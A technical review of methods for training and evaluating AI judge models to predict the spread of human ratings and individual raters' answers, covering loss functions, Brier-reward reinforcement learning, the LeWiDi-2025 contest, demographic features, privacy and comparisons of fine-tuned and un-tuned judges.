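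Lyu and colleagues compared the two losses by training small corrections to the internal activity of frozen judges, keeping everything else the same. With four judges and up to 11 ordered rating tasks, RPS gave a lower Jensen–Shannon distance in 39 of 42 comparisons. For their main judge, the mean distance fell from 0.389 to 0.370.

RPS's advantage on the Jensen–Shannon distance is surprising, because that distance also ignores the order of the ratings. When Lyu and colleagues measured the same judge by RPS itself, training on RPS improved the score by only 0.002. Cross-entropy may force a judge to keep some probability on every rating, while RPS lets it drop the unlikely ones. Most of these tasks have about three raters per item, and with so few raters the Jensen–Shannon distance can reward overconfidence.

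The KL results fit this explanation. The corrected judge had a higher KL than a calibrated un-tuned judge on 8 of 14 tasks, even though it had a lower Jensen–Shannon distance on 12 of the 14 in the same run. RPS is a sensible default when the distance between ratings matters, but a developer who needs reliable probabilities for rare ratings should also check KL.

### Scores longer than one token

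Chen and colleagues' method reads a single token, which is enough for ratings from 1 to 5. A score out of 100 may take several tokens, in which case the judge's probability for the first token covers many scores.

When a score spans several tokens, a judge can be trained by dividing the target distribution among the possible next tokens at each position. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) includes this among its methods for training models to produce random numbers from a stated distribution. Suppose the raters' scores are 7 (10%), 70 (20%), 75 (30%) and 80 (40%), and the model writes one digit at a time. The target for the first digit is 60% "7" and 40% "8". After a "7", the target is one-sixth for stopping, one-third for "0" and one-half for "5". The training loss is the KL divergence between the target and the model's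 predictions at each position.

Their other, simpler method draws complete numbers from the distribution and trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. Across 12 models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters, both methods typically cut the error to between a quarter and a half of its original size, even for kinds of distribution absent from the training data. In the main runs, the simpler method received about ten times as many training updates, but when Baldelli and colleagues gave both methods the same number, the results were statistically indistinguishable. Some models became worse at arithmetic.

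This shows that fine-tuning can teach a language model to match a distribution stated in the prompt. But the models did not have to predict from a text how people's ratings would be distributed, which is the harder part of a judge's task.

### Training a judge to write the probability

Li and colleagues train the judge to write the share of people who would prefer one reply to another. The judge can reason before it answers, and it needs only one output, whereas sampling repeated verdicts takes many.

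When there are ten votes per pair, the judge is trained with supervised fine-tuning. If seven votes favour A, the target text contains "0.7". The loss treats this number as text, so it penalizes probability on a wrong digit equally whether that digit is close to the correct one or far from it. In one version, a larger model is given the vote and writes reasoning that leads up to the number, and the judge learns to imitate both the reasoning and the number.

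Supervised fine-tuning would fail here if each pair had only one vote, because every target would be "0" or "1". On pairs that split people 60/40, the judge would learn to write "1" 60% of the time and "0" the rest. Its token probabilities would match the split, but any single reply would give 0 or 1 instead of 0.6.

Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning for this case. The judge writes a probability *p* that a rater will choose A, and the training program compares it with one vote *y*, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The reward is one minus the Brier score:

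$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

A reply without a readable number earns 0. If a share *p*\* of raters prefer A, the average reward is

$$p^*\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] + (1-p^*)\left[1-p^2\right] = 1 - p^*(1-p^*) - (p-p^*)^2$$

Only the last term depends on what the judge writes, and it is zero when *p* = *p*\*. The true share therefore earns the highest average reward. For a 60/40 pair, the rewards are:

| Judge writes | If the rater chose A | If the rater chose B | Average |
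|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Varying the answer doesn't increase the judge's reward. A judge that writes 0.5 half the time and 0.7 otherwise gets an average reward of 0.75, slightly less than one that always writes 0.6. If the judge were instead rewarded for naming the rater's choice, it would learn to name the majority's choice every time, because always naming A would average 0.60, while naming A 60% of the time would average only 0.52.

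The training algorithm has the judge write 32 replies to each prompt and makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. On any single pair, this still pushes the judge towards an extreme answer, because 0.9 earns a higher reward than 0.6 whenever the rater chose A. The judge is pushed towards 0.6 only over many similar pairs with different votes, so this method depends on pooling across pairs, just as cross-entropy on single labels does.

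Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, the log of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. It has the same optimum as the Brier reward, apart from a limit that keeps probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. It did worse in practice, probably because a few large penalties make training unstable. A confident miss can score −6.9 under the logarithmic reward, while the Brier reward never falls below 0.

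### Many prompts or many votes per prompt

Li and colleagues gave each method 50,000 labels. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one label each. All the labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than from people. The model played one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concise writing. An "everyday user" persona had four times the weight of each of the others.

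The test set had 1,000 more prompts, each with ten labels from the same source. Mean squared error (MSE) measures the gap between the judge's probability for an answer and the share of the ten labels that chose it. Agreement measures how often the judge picked the majority answer.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: MSE, agreement | Qwen-2.5-7B: MSE, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Un-tuned, writes a probability after reasoning | 0.107, 78.9% | 0.157, 72.4% |
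| Un-tuned, token probabilities | 0.116, 80.7% | 0.178, 73.8% |
| Un-tuned, temperature-scaled token probabilities | 0.084, 80.7% | 0.117, 74.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097, 83.1% | 0.114, 82.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning | 0.103, 82.1% | 0.103, 81.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076, 87.1% | 0.089, 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093, 85.5% | 0.119, 82.4% |

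Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward had the lowest error and the highest agreement on both models. On Gemma, however, temperature scaling beat supervised fine-tuning on MSE, 0.084 against 0.097, even though it fits only one number while fine-tuning updates 9 billion weights. It also had the lowest calibration error on Gemma, at 0.083 against 0.088 for the Brier reward. Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage at picking the majority answer, which softening the probabilities hardly affects.

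Even the best judge had an MSE of 0.076, or a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Sampling error in the test shares, each based on ten labels, can account for at most 0.025 of that MSE.

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on many prompts with one label each makes better use of a labeling budget than supervised fine-tuning on fewer prompts with several labels each. But their main comparison changed both the training method and the arrangement of the labels, so it can't separate the two effects. An additional experiment partly addresses this. When they applied the Brier reward to the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, Qwen improved on the un-tuned judge but did worse than with 50,000 prompts. At least within reinforcement learning, the variety of prompts mattered more than the precision of the labels.

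The experiments leave out the most obvious baseline, which is ordinary cross-entropy training on the 50,000 single labels, with the judge's token probabilities as its forecast. This has the same optimum as the Brier reward and takes much less computing, because the judge doesn't have to write 32 replies to every prompt. Until someone tests it on the same labels, the results support collecting labels for many different prompts more strongly than they support reinforcement learning.

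### Order effects and tests with human raters

The training data included every pair in both orders, with the label reversed to match. This should teach a judge to ignore which reply comes first, and it mostly did. When un-tuned Qwen wrote a probability, it favoured the same reply in both orders only 50% of the time. This rose to 83% after supervised fine-tuning and 90% after training with the Brier reward. Gemma started at 73% and reached 89% with the Brier reward.

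A judge should also give a reply the same probability in both orders. After Brier training, the two probabilities still differed by about 10 points on average for both models. Temperature scaling also reduced this gap, from 19 to 12 points on Gemma, but only by moving every probability towards 50%, which didn't make Gemma's verdicts any more consistent.

Li and colleagues then tested the judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three human experts. The Brier-trained Gemma matched the experts' majority verdict 73.2% of the time, and the Brier-trained Qwen 73.0%. In results taken from an earlier paper, GPT-4 scored 66.5% and JudgeLM-7B, a judge fine-tuned on 100,000 examples, scored 65.1%.

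This is encouraging for judges trained only on Gemini's labels, but the table has no row for un-tuned Gemma or Qwen, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed. The ranking also changes with the metric. PandaLM allows ties, and the F1 score used here weights wins, losses and ties equally. The Brier-trained Qwen scored 0.556 on it, below GPT-4's 0.618. Qwen's best score, 0.642, came from supervised fine-tuning with reasoning.

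The same problem arises with JudgeBench, which has pairs with a verifiably correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The Brier-trained Gemma scored 46.6%, between Gemini 1.5 Pro at 44.6% and GPT-4o at 50.9%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to predict disagreement doesn't harm performance on objective questions, but they don't report the same model's score before training, which is needed to show this.

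PandaLM and JudgeBench both test a single verdict per pair. Li and colleagues came closer to testing how well judges predict human opinion. They used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies. Visitors preferred Gemma 1.0 to its successor, Gemma 1.1, 43.4% of the time. The judges' estimates of this share ranged from 31% to 74%, and the closest, 36.6%, was about 7 points too low. Li and colleagues report that the fine-tuned judges came nearer to the true figure than the others. But an average over 900 prompts can be right even when the individual predictions are wrong, so a good estimate of the overall share doesn't show that a judge can predict which prompts divide people.

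## Can a judge predict how each rater will answer?

A rating distribution doesn't show who gave each answer. Suppose ten people compare 100 pairs of replies and split 6–4 on every pair. The same four people may prefer the shorter reply every time, or a different four may dissent on each pair. The soft labels are identical in both cases, but only in the first could a developer satisfy everyone by offering one brief chatbot and one thorough one.

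A judge can keep this information by predicting each rater's answer separately. If *P*(*k* | *x*, *r*) is the probability that rater *r* gives item *x* the answer *k*, the distribution for *m* raters is the average:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} P(k \mid x, r)$$

Averaging probabilities is safer than counting each rater's most likely answer. A judge that can't tell ten raters apart might give each of them a 60% chance of choosing A. The average is then 60% A, but counting the most likely answers gives 100% A.

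### One output per rater, and the simulated jury

Much of this work starts from the design in *Dealing with Disagreements*. An early language model, BERT, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. A separate small output layer for each rater, called a head, converts those numbers into probabilities that the rater will answer "hate speech" or "not hate speech". In training, the loss for a post includes only the predictions for raters who labelled it, but it updates the shared BERT model as well as their heads, so every head benefits from everyone's labels. For a new post, every head predicts a label, and the majority label becomes the overall prediction.

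The test data were 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by about three of 18 raters. The heads' vote matched the majority label with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Separate models for each rater took seven times as long to train as the heads and scored only 53.5. Disagreement among the heads also tracked disagreement among the raters better than the majority model's probabilities did. However, a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so a developer who only wants to find divisive posts doesn't need the heads.

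*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method from systems that recommend films. Its model predicts the rating a person would give from three inputs: the text, a learned list of numbers for that person, and similar lists for the groups they belong to. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the program draws matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of these averages.

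The model was trained on 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. On new comments, its predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average. The error rose to 0.81 when the only information about a rater was their groups, and to 0.90 when the model used only the text. The text-only model's error was much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while the full model's errors for the two groups were nearly equal (0.65 and 0.62).

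The full model also came closer to the average rating of ten-person panels, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. Gordon and colleagues attribute this to the size of the panels, since knowing which ten people voted helps to predict their average. The advantage would presumably shrink if the model had to predict the opinion of a whole population.

When 16 moderators of online communities chose juries, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the verdict changed on 14% of comments. We can't use accuracy scores to determine whether the new verdicts are better, because that depends on whose opinion should count.

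Later designs mostly change how the model learns who is answering. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and trains the model on groups instead of individuals. This gave better results than majority labels or individual modelling, and took fewer resources than training a model for each rater. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a small add-on for each rater to imitate both the person's labels and their written explanations. Another approach lists some of a rater's past answers in the prompt, and the model infers the rater's habits from them, so it needs no separate component for each rater.

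### The LeWiDi-2025 contest

The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organized, LeWiDi-2025 (short for Learning With Disagreements), used four datasets:

| Dataset | Question | Answers | Items | Raters | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (CSC) | How sarcastic is this reply? | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 4 to 6 |
| Irony (MultiPICo) | Is this reply ironic? | Yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 2 to 21 |
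| Paraphrase (Par) | Do two questions mean the same? | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| Inference (VariErr NLI) | Does a statement follow from a text? | One or more of 3 labels | 500 | 4 | Up to 4 |

The irony data covers nine languages. In the paraphrase and inference data, the raters also explained their answers.

Entrants could attempt two tasks. In the soft-label task, they predicted each item's soft label, scored by Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase and by Manhattan distance for irony and inference. In the individual task, they predicted each rater's answer. For irony and inference, the score was the share of wrong answers, and for sarcasm and paraphrase it was the average distance from the true rating, divided by the length of the scale. Lower scores are better in both tasks.

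One baseline guessed at random. The other ignored the item and relied on what was most common in the training data. According to *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025), in the individual task this second baseline predicted each rater's most frequent answer.

Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and nine described their systems in papers. They fall into three broad approaches.

**Training a model to use past answers.** Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, first trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on more than 40 other datasets that involve human variation or uncertainty. They then fine-tuned it on each contest dataset, using sequences of answers from a single rater to train it to infer a rater's habits from earlier answers. To predict a rater's next answer, they included an average of 16 to 35 of that rater's past answers in the prompt and computed the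 probability of each possible answer. They averaged these probabilities across raters to get the soft label. On ordered scales, they submitted the median of each rater's predicted distribution, because the median minimizes the expected distance from the rater's actual answer.

**Prompting without training.** In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o ten of a rater's past answers and asked it to predict the next one. They counted the predictions to get a soft label, or distribution of answers. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model Qwen3-32B to predict either the soft label or each rater's answer, apparently without showing it past answers. They drew ten predictions per item, then averaged the soft labels and took the most common prediction for each rater.

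**Fine-tuning smaller models.** Nguyen and Dang's entry, twinhter, combined a small BERT model with facts about the rater. The McMaster entry did much the same with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The models in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) and *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) were trained to predict the distribution of answers and each rater's answer together. Two other teams each worked on one dataset and predicted only soft labels. PromotionGo enlarged the irony data by translating it into another language and back. Uncertain Mis(Takes) had a language model write 128 explanations for each inference item and measured how much they conflicted.

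Ranks are based on each entry's average position across the four datasets, with statistical ties counted as ties. A dash marks a dataset that a team skipped, for which the organizers substituted the random baseline. In the soft-label task, the nine entries and two baselines scored as follows:

| Rank | Entry | Tuned on contest data | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
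| 1 | Opt-ICL | Yes | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| 2 | DeMeVa | No | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| 3 | twinhter | Yes | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| 4 | McMaster | Yes | 0.803 | 0.439 | 1.605 | 0.638 |
| 5 | BoN Appetit | No | 0.928 | 0.466 | 1.797 | 0.356 |
| 7 | PromotionGo | Yes | – | 0.428 | – | – |
| 8 | Most frequent | – | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| 9 | Uncertain Mis(Takes) | Yes | – | – | – | 0.308 |
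| 10 | NLP-ResTeam | Yes | 1.393 | 0.551 | 3.136 | 1.000 |
| 10 | LPI-RIT | Yes | 1.451 | 0.540 | 3.715 | – |
| 15 | Random | – | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

Seven of the nine also attempted the individual task:

| Rank | Entry | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| 2 | DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| 3 | twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
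| 4 | McMaster | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.199 | 0.343 |
| 5 | Most frequent | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| 6 | BoN Appetit | 0.231 | 0.414 | 0.228 | 0.272 |
| 8 | NLP-ResTeam | 0.291 | 0.326 | 0.418 | 0.345 |
| 10 | LPI-RIT | 0.331 | 0.324 | 0.437 | – |
| 11 | Random | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

Judges can predict individual raters' answers on some tasks, but on irony only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the most-frequent baseline, and it still got 29% of answers wrong.

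The twinhter results on paraphrase and inference overstate how well a judge could predict raters' answers on new texts. Nguyen and Dang added the rater's explanation of an answer to the model's input when predicting that same answer. An explanation such as "The companies are different" almost reveals the rating, and a judge scoring a new text would not have one. On sarcasm, where raters wrote no explanations, adding information about the rater made the predicted soft labels slightly worse (0.86 with it and 0.835 without, where lower is better).

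The top three entries all built their soft labels from individual predictions, which Leonardelli and colleagues take as a sign that understanding raters improves predictions overall. Other results make this less certain. PromotionGo ignored the raters and tied for first on irony. On sarcasm, Ignatev and colleagues reached 0.792 from individual predictions and almost the same, 0.797, by fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on the soft labels with the Wasserstein distance as part of the loss. Each soft label also came from a handful of people whose identities the entrants knew, so modelling those people helps in the way it helped with Gordon and colleagues' ten-person panels, but a developer who wants the opinion of a wider population would not get that help.

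### Tuned and prompted systems

Comparing the entries with one another can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because they used different models and different information. Sorensen and Choi's tests of their own system are more informative. They removed one part at a time and measured the scores on the individual task:

| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
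| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Only one past answer in the prompt | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No demographic details | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| No fine-tuning on the contest dataset | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No added training at all | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| No added training, 27-billion-parameter model | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

Fine-tuning on the contest data helped on sarcasm and irony, which had tens of thousands of training ratings. The tuned model beat an untuned model more than twice its size. Fine-tuning made no significant difference on paraphrase and inference, which had about 1,500 training ratings each. Their test sets had only 50 items, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

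Including a rater's past answers in the prompt improved predictions on all four datasets. On the paraphrase dataset, the prompt also included the rater's identifier, so the tuned model could in principle have used what it learned about that rater in training. Its error still nearly doubled when the prompt included only one past answer.

Un-tuned systems can therefore compete if they are given a rater's earlier answers, though the choice of model matters a lot. With the same kind of prompt, Ignatev and colleagues' soft-label score on sarcasm (lower is better) was 0.792 with GPT-4o, 0.950 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.157 with Llama 3.1 70B, barely better than the baseline's 1.170. The models' predictions matched some raters' specific habits. One paraphrase rater used 0 far more than the others did, and the predictions reflected this. The models also never predicted a 0 for two raters who rarely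 gave one. But they often predicted that all raters would agree where a text seemed straightforward. When someone reminisced about old Indian coins and another user replied "How old are you?", most raters called the reply ironic, which is hard to guess from the words.

The BoN Appetit entry, which had a model reason about each item, beat the baseline on all four soft-label datasets. But on irony it mispredicted 41% of individual raters' answers, compared with the baseline's 32%.

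Ruiz and colleagues tried to improve the predictions with best-of-N sampling, in which a second model grades the reasoning behind each of ten predictions and only the one with the best grade is kept. This method raised the number of correct answers by 14% and 18% on two sets of mathematics problems. On the sarcasm training data, where lower scores are better, it scored 1.01, compared with 1.00 for a single prediction and 0.91 for the average of all ten. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning about opinions is too vague to grade step by step. Picking the prediction closest to the soft label with hindsight would have scored 0.51, but some of that improvement is luck, since a soft label from four to six people is noisy.

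Fine-tuning did not guarantee good predictions either. NLP-ResTeam and LPI-RIT both trained on the contest data but finished below the most-frequent baseline in both tasks.

### Few labels per rater, and new raters

A separate head for each rater works badly for raters who labelled few examples. On the GoEmotions comments, with 82 raters, the heads in *Dealing with Disagreements* did better than training on the majority label for only two of six emotions. Some raters had never used a particular label in the training data, so their heads had no examples of it to learn from. With only the 53 raters who had given more than 1,000 labels each, the heads did better on four emotions, though mostly by less than the variation between training runs.

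*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* points out that crowdsourced datasets tend to have many raters who each label a few items, which leaves little data on each rater. It addresses this by learning a compact representation of each rater. Another option is to group similar raters and pool their labels, but this can hide real differences within a group. Putting a rater's past answers in the prompt needs the least data, since DeMeVa used only ten per rater.

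New raters are harder to predict because the judge hasn't learned their habits in training. In principle, a new rater could answer 20 or 30 questions and the judge could read those answers in its prompt. Sorensen and Choi list this as an advantage of their method, but LeWiDi-2025 didn't test it because every rater in its test sets had also appeared in training. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* used hundreds of labels per rater and leaves predicting new raters from only a few examples as an open problem.

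A developer who only wants the distribution of answers can treat the known raters as a sample and average their predicted answers, without predicting how new raters would answer. This estimate still has the sampling error of a panel that size, which is severe for the four raters in the paraphrase data.

### Demographic traits

A judge predicts an unfamiliar rater's answers poorly from age, gender or race. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They gave one version only the text, and gave others the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary rater identifier, or both.

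When the test raters had also appeared in training, the traits improved predictions a little and the identifier improved them much more. Adding the traits to the identifier made no difference. With new raters, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the gains from using traits came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. Predictions did not consistently improve for people who shared their combination with many others. The model was apparently using a rare combination to identify one person, whose habits it had learned from that person's ratings. All the raters were from the United States, and the study covered only four traits, so others, such as political views, might help more.

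Some results suggest that demographic information does help. In *Jury Learning*, knowing a rater's groups reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81, but the model had also seen those raters in training, so rare combinations of groups may again have identified individual raters. The McMaster team found that nationality and ethnicity improved their predictions, while Sorensen and Choi found that demographics helped only slightly on irony and not at all on the other datasets.

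*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models can predict a subgroup's overall opinion better than human raters can, including raters from that subgroup. This is compatible with Orlikowski and colleagues' results, because a group's average can be easy to predict even when its members' individual answers are not. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men find a joke offensive. A judge that predicts both figures is exactly right about each group. But if it guesses each person's answer from their gender, it will be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

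### Privacy

A model of each rater is also a record of that person's opinions, often on subjects such as race and religion. Replacing names with random numbers protects raters less than it seems to if the file also lists their traits. Orlikowski and colleagues' model could recognize some raters by four traits alone. The *Jury Learning* interface shows the developer a juror's background along with all of that person's ratings.

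Leaving out demographic details is an easy precaution, and the contest results suggest that it reduces accuracy only slightly once the judge has past answers. But without those details, a developer can't check whether the panel resembles the population or choose a jury by group. One compromise is to store the details separately and use them only for those purposes. Raters may also reveal who they are in their written explanations, so those need care too.

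## Do fine-tuned judges predict the consensus verdict better than un-tuned ones?

The answer depends on which un-tuned judge is used for comparison. Comparing a model with itself before fine-tuning shows what it learned from the labels, while comparing a small fine-tuned judge with a stronger un-tuned one shows which a developer should use. These comparisons can give opposite answers. On MT-Bench, for example, Chen and colleagues' distribution-trained Qwen did slightly better than un-tuned Qwen but worse than un-tuned GPT-4o.

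Researchers often report a judge's scores only before or only after fine-tuning. The PandaLM test, for example, left out the judges' scores before training. Other studies test judges that someone else fine-tuned for a different task, which gives little evidence of how training on labels from the task itself would change the results.

### What judges notice and what they value

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits a verdict into two steps, noticing how two replies differ and deciding which differences matter. The researchers gave 21 un-tuned judges 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public collections. Each judge picked an overall winner and, in separate prompts, the reply with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy and factual accuracy. The researchers asked every attribute question with the replies in both orders and kept an answer only if the judge picked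 the same reply both times.

Judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of these attribute comparisons, not far below the 91.9% for judges that picked the same winner. Both figures exclude two judges that were badly affected by the order of the replies. A small test with people gave a similar result. Seven raters compared two answers to someone choosing a stand mixer. All seven found one answer more concise and the other more vivid, but three preferred the concise answer, three preferred the vivid one, and one abstained.

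To measure what each judge values, Cao and colleagues predicted its overall choices from its own attribute answers:

$$P(\text{judge picks } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_a w_a d_a)}}$$

Here *d<sub>a</sub>* records which reply has more of attribute *a*, *w<sub>a</sub>* is how strongly that attribute affects the judge's choice, and *b* is a constant. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted on either half of the data, but weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. For example, Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy more than correctness.

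The 85.9% figure overstates how much the judges agree. When they picked different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64% on factual accuracy, two of the attributes that influence them most. The percentages also exclude comparisons where either judge was undecided, which make up about 90% of cases for final-answer correctness. When two judges agreed on every attribute they had both decided, with at least 20 such attributes, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one. Differences in how the judges weight attributes explain part of the disagreement, and the rest may come from unmeasured qualities or noise.

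Still, if a judge model already detects most of the qualities raters notice, it may only need to learn how raters weigh them, which should take fewer labels than learning to judge from scratch.

### How many labels fine-tuning needs

Cao and colleagues tested this on four judges, using 35,156 labelled pairs for training and 11,765 for testing. About two-thirds of the pairs have human preference labels. The rest have labels from AI models or from benchmarks that supply a reference answer.

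They compared three ways of adapting a judge. Fine-tuning used LoRA. Reweighting left the model alone and fitted new attribute weights for each collection. Rubric prompting took the six attributes with the largest fitted weights and wrote them into the prompt as criteria. The table gives the share of test labels that each judge matched:

| Method | Training labels | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
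|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Un-tuned | 0 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 4,352 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 35,156 | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| Rubric prompting | 35,156 | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Reweighting | 544 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Reweighting | 1,088 | 66.0% | 67.8% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Reweighting | 2,176 | 66.7% | 68.2% | 71.9% | 69.0% |
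| Reweighting | 4,352 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Reweighting | 35,156 | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |

With 4,352 labels, fine-tuning made no difference on average. One judge gained 1.9 points, another lost 2.1, and the other two barely changed. With 35,156 labels, all four improved, by an average of 5.6 points. Fine-tuning therefore starts to help somewhere between these two label counts, a range nobody tested. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels, fine-tuning would overtake reweighting at roughly 10,000 to 19,000 labels for the three Qwen judges. For Llama 4 Scout, fine-tuning never overtook reweighting. The labels come from 17 collections with different standards, so a developer with one task and one consistent standard might need fewer.

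Reweighting did better than fine-tuning with few labels because there is far less to learn. On three of the four judges, reweighting with 544 labels beat fine-tuning with 4,352. But it takes 174 model calls per pair, because each of the 87 attribute questions is asked in two orders. Using only the six attributes from the rubric reduces this to 12 calls and lowers accuracy by about one point. The six-criterion rubric leaves the judge to decide how much each criterion counts, and it did worse than the six learned weights on three judges and equally well on the fourth.

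Kimi K3 was the most accurate of the 21 un-tuned judges, averaging about 72.7% across the collections when weighted by number of test pairs. The fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B roughly matched it at 72.9%, and the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter version was 3 points ahead. When trained on only 4,352 labels, the 4B model was 7 points behind, so it needed tens of thousands of labels to match the much stronger Kimi K3.

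Some of the small judge's improvement probably has little to do with taste. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B matched only 33.7% of the labels on one collection of summaries, where guessing would get 50%. Cao and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as errors, so many of its errors may have been unusable answers. Reweighting raised the figure to 61.1%, which alone adds 2.3 points to the judge's overall accuracy, and fine-tuning may have fixed the same fault.

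On another collection, RM-Bench, a judge can do well by choosing the plainer text, because the pairs set a plain, correct reply against a more elaborately formatted wrong one. But RM-Bench has only 286 test pairs, so it can account for at most 0.9 of the 9.2 points that Qwen3.5-4B gained from full fine-tuning.

### Creative writing as a test of taste

Two collections of creative writing from 2025 seem to disagree about whether fine-tuning helps.

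*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. In each pair, the story with more upvotes is labelled the better one. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner was the newer story. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the totals had to differ by at least 25%. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

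Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at picking the more popular story from 58% to 78%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60% to about the same level. Both fine-tuned models beat the best un-tuned judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73%.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed those with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven experts trained for eight hours, then scored texts from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative enough to publish). A pair qualified if at least two of three experts preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart.

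Here the fine-tuned judges' lead was smaller and less consistent. Seven reward models averaged 58.2%, compared with 53.9% for 14 un-tuned judges. The lead came from three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, which scored 57%, 63% and 82% on the English pairs. The other four, which give each text a single score, averaged only 52.7%.

The results differ mainly because none of the seven reward models tested on WritingPreferenceBench had trained on its labels, whereas the LitBench models had trained on tens of thousands of labels from the same forum as their test. WritingPreferenceBench has no training set, so it can only test whether judges tuned for other purposes, such as AceMath, which was built to score mathematics, share its experts' taste.

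Ying and colleagues' conclusion that judging creative work requires written reasoning is hard to accept. Two of the three reasoning models scored no better than the best un-tuned judge, Doubao 1.5 Pro, which got 69% on the English pairs. Two models of the same size and series, but with different base models, scored 57% and 82%. In LitBench, training a judge to reason before giving its verdict lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

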